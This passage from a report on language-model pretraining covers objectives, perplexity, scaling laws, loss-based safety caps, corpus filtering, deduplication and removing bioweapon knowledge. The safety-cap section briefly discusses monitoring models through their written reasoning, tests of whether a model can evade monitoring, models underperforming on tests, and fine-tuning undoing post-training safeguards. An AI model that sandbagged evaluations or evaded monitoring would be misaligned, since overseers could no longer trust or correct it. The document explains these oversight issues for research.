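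Most of these studies compare models by their loss or perplexity on new text. Sahoo and colleagues found that this can mislead when the models belong to different families. To match the loss of next-token prediction, masked diffusion needed about 14 times as much compute, their uniform-state model Duo about 23 times and Eso-LM about 32 times. Despite its worse perplexity, Duo at 1.7 billion parameters beat masked diffusion on GSM8K and on four of six multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, though three of those four wins were by a point or less.

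Duo's smaller lead over next-token prediction on GSM8K is less certain. The test has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a lead of 2.9 points could be due to chance. The lead also came after fine-tuning on 385,000 maths examples, many of them produced with GPT-4. Next-token prediction led on the six other tests, often by much more. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 72.7, compared with 53.4 for Duo and 50.5 for masked diffusion.

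Perplexity misleads partly because each way of corrupting text gives a different upper bound on the loss. Suppose two models have the same true loss of 2.50, but one has a bound of 2.60 and the other 2.80. Their reported perplexities would be 13.5 and 16.4, even though they predict text equally well. Within one family the bound is the same, so perplexity is still a reasonable guide.

Perplexity also doesn't measure generation speed. Sahoo and colleagues generated text at different speeds and scored it by how predictable it was to Llama 2. Next-token models scored best below 200 tokens per second, Duo from 200 to 400 and above 600, and Eso-LM from 400 to 600.

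### Matching the objective to the use

Next-token prediction is still the sensible default for a general text generator because it makes the best use of a given amount of compute when fresh text is available. Adding about 1/64 of masked diffusion appears to have almost no downside, but it needs testing on a much larger model first. A diffusion model makes more sense when speed matters more than the quality of each sentence.

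An encoder for classification or search should finish its training with masking. Starting from a suitable existing decoder probably takes less compute than training from scratch, provided the masking stage is long enough. A high masking rate is a good first guess for search, but question answering requires testing several rates.

None of these experiments measured how well models fill gaps in a text, so the choice of objective for that task depends on weaker evidence. Rearranging documents for next-token training has the better record, since several large code models use it. Masked diffusion can use the text on both sides of a gap without rearranging, but in its standard form it starts with a fixed number of blanks, and a programmer rarely knows how many tokens are missing.

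When text is scarce, raising the weight decay is a better first step than changing the objective, because it is easier and because any comparison without it will make diffusion look better than it is. A developer can then try masked inputs or a mixed objective. Nobody has yet compared those two with equally strong weight decay, so it isn't clear which is better.

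## How far a lower pretraining loss means a more capable model

Loss is a poor way to compare masked diffusion with next-token prediction, but developers who use only next-token prediction rely on it constantly. They measure it on text kept out of training and treat a drop in loss as a sign that the model has become generally more capable.

People use this idea to support three claims: that loss predicts what a base model can do, that it ranks finished systems after post-training, and, most recently, that it could serve as a safety limit on how powerful a model companies build. OpenAI put forward the last claim in November 2026. The evidence is much better for the claim about base models than for the other two.

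### Scaling laws and bits per byte

Developers trust loss partly because it falls so predictably. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that estimates the loss of a larger one. A well-known example comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the text's entropy, which no model can remove. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. The formula does not predict what a model with that loss can do.

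These numbers also apply only to one kind of text and one tokeniser. To compare models with different tokenisers, researchers often convert the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The sentence about the keys had a total loss of 24.45 over 40 bytes, or 0.88 bits per byte. If another tokeniser split it into 12 tokens instead of nine and the total stayed the same, the loss per token would drop from 2.72 to 2.04, but the bits per byte would still be 0.88.

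Converting the units doesn't make losses on different texts comparable. Code is full of repeated names and matching brackets, so a mediocre model can have a lower loss on code than an excellent one has on news articles. A comparison is fair only if every model is tested on the same text and none of them trained on it.

### What loss predicts about a base model

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well about 30 public models from different developers compressed recent web pages, code and mathematics papers. It then compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. In each area the relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95 between compressed size and benchmark score.

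The correlation of −0.95 between models' compression and their scores is a strong result for models that differ a lot in size and quality, but it is less useful for choosing between two similar ones. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, estimating a model's score from its compression would still have a typical error of nearly 5 points.

Models with the same pretraining loss can also differ in capability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on simplified text from generators with known word probabilities, so they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. Some models at that minimum did better than others on downstream tasks. Training for longer after the loss stopped falling, using a larger network, or changing the training algorithm could each improve downstream performance. The better models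 tended to be at "flatter" solutions, where a small change to the parameters barely changes the loss.

Xie and colleagues' earlier work on in-context learning found something similar: larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones at equal loss. These experiments show that models with equal loss can differ in capability, but they don't show how much this matters in a large training run. No model of web text has reached the lowest possible loss, so developers can usually still improve a model by lowering its loss.

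A model's confidence can also make its loss misleading. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.80. Its average loss is 0.50. Another is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is 0.70, because each mistake has a loss of 4.61, so the less accurate model has the better perplexity. This matters less for base models, which tend to be fairly well calibrated, than for models after reinforcement learning, which made GPT-4 less calibrated.

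### OpenAI's loss curve

The leading companies rarely publish their losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus, and that progress in building better compressors is therefore key to understanding progress in AI.

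The post reports log-perplexity, another name for the average cross-entropy loss, for OpenAI's base models. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.80 for the most recent models. A model would get these losses if it gave every correct token a probability of 0.37, 0.40 and above 0.45 respectively. The change applies to every token, though it looks small for models that differ so much in use.

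Abilities are easy to match to points on the loss scale only after a model has been tested. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points. A developer can forecast that the next model will have a loss of 0.75, for example, without knowing what it will be able to do.

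Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They fitted two straight lines to the data, in which log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

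There are several reasons to be cautious about this acceleration. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and if newer models trained on more code, their loss could fall faster on code than on other text. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. That would affect comparisons with the oldest models more than it would affect the bend in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, which the blog doubts but doesn't rule out.

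Even if the bend is real, it may not continue. *gw's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied a backlog of improvements and unused computing power, so the rapid fall is partly the result of catching up.

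Anthropic's figures fit that explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR has since noted that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

### What post-training adds

Pachocki's figures describe models at the end of pretraining. The systems people use have also had post-training, and many write out long reasoning before they answer. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. He is impressed by how well log-perplexity still matches the performance people notice, but points out that it measures prediction, not success at tasks.

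Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect the gains from that stage.

OpenAI's models show how large those gains can be. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures from Kaplan's post. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

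| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and they score far above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

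Loss therefore can't rank finished systems, but it is still relevant. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack o3's reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher in the table. Kaplan's summary, which Faisal quotes, is that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most.

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet capabilities improved faster during much of that period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

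In 2026 the reverse happened. OpenAI's loss started falling much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration. Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers offered as a hypothesis on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length, and both skills raise benchmark scores. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from prediction afterwards, the index could keep rising steadily even as the loss fell faster.

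It is hard to tell from the dates alone what made AI capabilities improve faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began using more computation to answer questions, more reinforcement learning and more reasoning tokens within the same few months. One of the four measures it examined, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions, which may be why progress there didn't speed up.

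### Progress at a fixed loss

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much capability rises without any improvement in prediction. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each, he measured the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for the tokeniser, on text published after the models' training data ended. He then fitted a linear formula to predict the finished model's Epoch score from this log-perplexity and the release date.

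At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best scores among open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same era. Progress at fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was almost the same for loss measured on web pages, code or a miscellaneous mixture. This is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's use of code, although the evidence comes from other companies' models.

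The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but it uses the release date as well as loss, and a high figure is easier to get when the models range from small to enormous. The 6.9 points include the effect of anything that changed over time and isn't reflected in the base model's loss. Better post-training is the obvious candidate, but training aimed at the benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

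### Loss as a safety limit

Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Limiting loss has an advantage over the more familiar idea of limiting compute, because better training methods reach the same loss with fewer operations and a compute limit doesn't account for that. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

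Based on the table above, a cap on pretraining loss set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov calculates that if his estimate carries over to the leading closed models, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown may be smaller still, because companies would presumably put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict.

Kaplan expects this too and thinks it could make matters worse, because a cap could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. But there is also a safety reason to restrain pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading their written reasoning, and that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write any. A limit on loss would slow the growth of this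 ability, which monitoring written reasoning can't detect. Which risk is larger depends on how safely developers can do heavy reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Developers could also game the limit, since changes to the training setup or test format can shift the number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists this among Kaplan's objections. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise.

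A milder change would be enough to raise a model's loss well above GPT-3.5's. Suppose line breaks make up 5% of the tokens in a test, and a developer alters a model to give them a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.90. Its average loss would rise by 0.34, for example from 0.80 to 1.14. The developer could undo the change after the test.

Companies normally want a good benchmark score, so evaluators worry that models have memorised the test. Under a limit on how low a model's loss can be, memorising the test would bring a company closer to the limit, so evaluators would instead have to look for deliberately poor predictions. They would also need a common test text, because each company currently measures loss on its own data.

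Kaplan proposes replacing the single limit with three measurements: a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the results. These measurements would cover the gains from reinforcement learning, though a model could underperform on the tests. A developer can measure a finished model's capabilities only after post-training. Loss is available throughout pretraining, so it could still be a useful early warning even if it is a poor limit.

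## Choosing, cleaning and repeating the training text

Anyone comparing losses has to keep the test text fixed. Developers are free to change the training text, though, and when they do, the same formula rewards different things. The training loss is an average over the corpus. If a share w of the tokens comes from source A and the rest from source B,

loss = w × (average loss on A) + (1 − w) × (average loss on B)

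Suppose A is maths pages, B is shopping pages, and a small network has room to learn only one more thing. It could learn some algebra, which would lower its loss on maths pages by 0.50, or the usual layout of a product description, which would lower its loss on shopping pages by 0.05.

| Share of maths pages | Drop in loss from algebra | Drop in loss from product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.010 | 0.049 |
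| 20% | 0.100 | 0.040 |

Training on the first corpus favours product descriptions over algebra by almost five to one, while training on the second favours algebra. A bigger network could learn both, so the mixture affects it less.

A larger model doesn't help when two sources disagree and the context gives no clue which one the text came from. Suppose "The keys to the cabinet" is followed by "are" 95% of the time in edited text and 70% of the time in unedited text. If a tenth of the corpus is edited, the best possible model gives "are" a probability of 0.725. If four fifths is edited, the probability is 0.90.

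### From web pages to text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots dating back to 2007. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI turned the archive into a corpus for its open models.

| Step | Web pages left |
|---|---|
| Extract the text | 252.6 billion |
| Apply rules and keep only English | 38.8 billion |
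| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Cut repeated passages out of pages | 9.7 billion |
| Choose by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

The first step is to separate a page's text from its menus and code. Common Crawl supplies a text-only version of each page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too much boilerplate, including menus. Models scored clearly higher when trained on text from a different extraction program. The team, at Hugging Face, trained over 70 models in tests like this one, usually changing one step at a time, to build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus.

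Crude rules then drop pages that are very short, full of symbols or on a list of blocked sites. C4, the corpus behind T5, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule raised HellaSwag scores more than any of C4's other rules, but it also removed about 30% of the tokens. FineWeb instead drops pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of the tokens. Rules like these favour continuous prose and presumably remove a good deal of poetry along with the junk.

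### Removing duplicates

A passage that appears 60,000 times in a corpus counts 60,000 times as much in the loss as one that appears once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 60,000 times in C4, even though C4's developers had already removed some duplicates.

Exact repeats are fairly easy to find. A program sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so repeated passages end up next to each other. Lee and colleagues removed repeats of 50 tokens or more.

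Near-copies are harder to find, because comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long. The usual shortcut, MinHash, starts by listing each page's runs of five consecutive words. The similarity of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has five runs. Changing "table" to "floor" changes only the last one, so the two sentences share four of six distinct runs, a similarity of 0.67.

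A hash function then gives each run a fixed but effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each page. Every run in the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, so the pages' smallest numbers match with a probability equal to their similarity. FineWeb's program repeats this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For pages with similarity s,

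chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This comes to 5% at a similarity of 0.50, 77% at 0.75 and more than 99.9% at 0.90. The two sentences about keys would match 43% of the time.

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without duplicates, then had them write text with no prompt. A model trained for one pass over the original corpus copied 1.9% of its tokens from the training data in passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing near-copies cut this to 0.19%, and removing repeated passages cut it to 0.14%. Perplexity on other text was no worse and sometimes better. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed the drop in memorisation but noted that no practical method finds every copy.

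Duplicates also distort evaluation. One older model had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on the rest, so its low average was partly due to memorization.

Removing more duplicates isn't always better. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all of their web snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved their models. For a snapshot from 2013, a model trained on the 10% of text they kept was worse than one trained on the 90% they deleted. The kept text included more adverts and lists of keywords, probably because people keep and copy good pages, which then turn up in later snapshots. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and worked better.

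Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across the whole corpus, although they knew that the number of copies of a page is related to its quality. They preferred to start with one copy of everything and then deliberately repeat the best pages.

### Training a classifier to recognise good text

Rules can't separate clear explanations from fluent but empty pages. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu by selecting pages from FineWeb for their educational value. They first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages for this from 0 to 5. Rating the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small model to imitate the ratings. They applied it to all 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

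They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. The educational text raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC's school science questions from 46% to 57%. Measured by perplexity, the FineWeb-Edu model was better than the ordinary FineWeb model at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit, Twitter and the web in general.

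The DataComp-LM project released DCLM-Baseline in the same year, using a classifier that needs less compute and is trained to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples are instructions with answers and explanations from Reddit's ELI5 forum. Ettinger and colleagues used the same examples and added chat conversations. *OPEN-1B* (2026) still takes most of its web text from the two 2024 corpora.

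Newer open corpora do a little better than DCLM. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports an average benchmark score 1.82 points higher after training on 200 billion tokens, and 1.95 points higher after a trillion.

Filtering text with a classifier reintroduces the human judgement that self-supervised training was meant to avoid. The label after "The keys to the cabinet" is still whatever the writer wrote, but a model's rating now determines whether the sentence is in the corpus. That rating reflects the developers' instructions and the human preferences used in the model's post-training. Licensing can also affect which model is used. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) re-rated all 24.5 billion FineWeb pages using another model's labels because of objections to the restrictions attached to Llama-3.

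It is also unclear how well these classifiers recognise quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that a classifier trained to tell good examples apart from web text mostly learns to recognise text that is unlike web text, so it favours some of the good examples over others. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from failing to passing.

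On average, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower than Llama's. But the comparison covered only 100 documents, and the researchers had picked those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

### Mixing the sources

Curation also sets the weights in the loss directly, through how much of each source goes in. These are the main sources for Olmo 3:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
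|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Maths web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |

The mix includes the code about three times and the maths pages more than four times. To choose the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture. They fitted formulas that predict performance on each benchmark task from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, keeping repetition below a limit.

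The resulting web mixture contains much more science and software than the web does. In a test with one-billion-parameter models, it lowered the average loss on 54 benchmark tasks by 0.056 bits per byte, though loss rose slightly on 13 of them. Benchmarks therefore influence what the model learns even before fine-tuning.

After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 goes through midtraining on 100 billion selected tokens, still with next-token prediction. About 58% of the midtraining text is synthetic, meaning that other models generated most of it. The synthetic text includes maths problems, Python code, questions with answers, and written-out reasoning. Another 10% of the midtraining text is code that the team rearranged for fill-in-the-middle training.

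Ettinger and colleagues keep this material for the end partly because there is too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens. Questions and answers also affect benchmark scores so much that they would make the other sources hard to judge. To test a new source with little compute, the team continues training a model on 5 billion tokens from that source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compares the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text.

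### Choosing tokens and rewriting pages

A filter accepts or rejects whole pages. The team that trained Rho-1, a model from 2024, selected individual tokens instead. This method first needs a reference model trained on a small amount of good text. A program then computes, for each token in the main corpus,

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

and only the tokens with the highest excess count towards the training loss. The others stay in the input as context. In the example sentence, the model had a loss of 6.21 on "cabinet" and 0.92 on "are". If the reference model's losses are 6.10 and 0.30, the excess is 0.11 for "cabinet" and 0.62 for "are". Training would skip "cabinet", which neither model can guess, and concentrate on "are", which a better model evidently can.

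Scoring fewer positions would have hurt BERT, but a next-token model makes more predictions than it needs, and many of them are either already easy or too hard to learn. The main weakness is the dependence on the reference model, because training moves towards whatever text that model's developers thought was good.

Developers can also have a model rewrite web pages, for example as plainer prose or as questions and answers, with the facts still coming from the page. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites a project called BeyondWeb, in which training on rewritten text was 7.7 times faster than on raw web text. Ordinary filtering also beats raw web text, so this figure doesn't show how much the rewriting itself adds.

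The rewriting model can introduce mistakes, and its style spreads through the corpus. The Wikipedia experiment also showed that a bad page, once rewritten, looks like a good one to a classifier. It is therefore safer to filter before rewriting, as earlier projects did.

### Better text or better models?

An experiment published in September 2026 tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining came from data. The researchers chose one public model recipe (including the network's design and training settings) and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained a model on each of the 49 combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, which contains about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb.

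Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so they used the average score on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They then asked how much compute each corpus or recipe needed to reach a given score. With a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data since 2019 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better models had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. These gains work out to about 51% a year for data and 24% for models.

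A model effect plus a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, which the researchers take as a sign that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent. Their totals make this less clear. The 2025 recipe and corpus together gave a gain of 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, but multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives about 44-fold. Either the gains overlap or the estimates are rather noisy.

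The bigger problem is that all the models were tiny. A small network can learn only some of what is in its training text, as in the algebra example. Many of the advances in model design were meant to keep enormous training runs stable, which doesn't help in a small run. The researchers make both points themselves.

The benchmarks were also fairly easy and tested mostly English prose. The Pile, a varied corpus that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because most of its text was little help on these tests. UltraFineWeb's lead may come partly from selection for tests like these, because its developers used a classifier to find text that makes trained models perform better.

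Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be due to better data. That seems likely enough for small models, but the experiment can't settle the question for large ones, and it didn't test synthetic text.

### How quickly repeated text loses its value

Strict filters leave less text, so a developer who wants a long training run has to repeat it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to measure how much repetition hurts performance. They trained their largest model for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

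They summarised the results in a formula for how many fresh tokens a repeated corpus is worth:

D′ = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, one fewer than the number of passes. The 15 comes from fitting the data. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens it gives

| Passes | Tokens processed | Value in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
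| 4 | 400 billion | 370 billion |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,050 billion |
| 64 | 6,400 billion | 1,580 billion |

However long the training, the value never exceeds 1,600 billion.

The formula implies that extra passes can be useless but never harmful, and that isn't true. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through some runs, such as those with 44 passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly, by training models of the same size on fresh text as well. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. After that, the value fell faster than the older formula predicts. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, at about

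2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24 passes

This gives between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and nearly 11 at 300. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives about 25 passes for the same point. Chai and Xiong's main models had at most 361 million parameters, so their exact numbers may not carry over to large models. But Chai and Xiong didn't have to infer the value of a repeat from a fitted curve, a step that magnifies small errors.

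Larger models do best with fewer passes over a fixed corpus. The best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) likewise found that a 520-million-parameter model did better with eight repetitions of a set of maths and science text than with 16. A developer who uses small models to choose the number of passes will therefore tend to choose too many for a larger one.

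The spacing of repeats also affects the loss. Training on one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with making the same number of passes over the whole corpus.

None of these limits is fixed. Stronger weight decay and objectives that hide different words on each pass make repetition less harmful. Another option is to add other material. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could help as much as doubling the corpus, even for tasks in ordinary language.

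### Filtering less instead of repeating more

DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter example of the scaling law uses 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need more than five passes over DCLM-Baseline. Many developers train on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

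A looser quality filter is often better. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a model trained on the top 1% of pages by quality repeated them so often that its loss was 2.80 after 30 billion tokens. A model trained on a broader selection from the top 10% reached 2.33.

Ettinger and colleagues combine the two approaches. In one of their examples, they discard the worst 40% of pages on a topic, repeat the best 5% seven times, and use the rest fewer times. This kind of gradual scheme worked better than using only the best quarter once.

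Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go much further and argue that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of many sizes for many passes on each. With most of the filters, small models always did better on the filtered text than on the unfiltered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text. The test text included C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are filtered, so the comparison wasn't biased towards raw web pages.

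Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the training text on purpose. Random strings of letters barely affected large models, and extra web pages with the words in random order improved them. "France" and "Paris" still occur together on a shuffled page, and word2vec learns from this kind of co-occurrence. Large models probably tolerate junk because they have enough spare capacity to learn to handle it separately, whereas a small model has to learn less from the rest of the text.

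Filtering still makes sense for now, because the amount of training needed for unfiltered text to give better results than filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a corpus of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in their source, reaching that point would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. The estimate extends their results to a corpus 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so it could be much too high or much too low.

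They also expect false statements in otherwise normal prose to do harm at any scale. Random letters are easy to recognise as junk, but a model that often encounters "The capital of France is Copenhagen" in such prose will learn the wrong capital. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Most of the pages neither supported nor contradicted the right answer, but those that supported it outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

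## Choosing training text to shape what a model knows and how it behaves

A page can be accurate and well written and still contain something a developer doesn't want a model to learn. The next-token loss rewards a model for imitating all of its training text, including any falsehoods, insults, private phone numbers and dangerous biological information.

Developers mostly deal with harmful behaviour in post-training, for example by teaching a model to refuse certain requests. They can also change the pretraining corpus by leaving out harmful text, labelling it as harmful, or adding text that shows the behaviour they want.

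### Leaving out dangerous biology

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards from post-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of models from the start. They trained next-token models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to these weapons and some without it.

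Their filter has two stages. A program searches each document for terms that a language model extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. If it finds at least two, the document goes to a fine-tuned ModernBERT, which estimates whether the content is hazardous. More than 90% of documents never reach this encoder, so running it takes less than 1% of the compute used for training. In the main pretraining stage, the team skipped the encoder and deleted every document that the term search flagged, 8.4% of the total. In the final 50 billion tokens, using the encoder cut the share deleted from 9.4% to 5.0%.

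The test was WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, while random guessing should get 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that hides the options, calculates the probability of each answer separately, and compares the results. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on both versions, and no better than guessing on the second. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading didn't fall.

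The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and they resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal vectors when a forbidden subject comes up. It quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same training didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The researchers admit that a determined attacker could train for more than 10,000 steps, but suspect that finding good enough text would be harder than the training itself.

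### What the filter costs and what it misses

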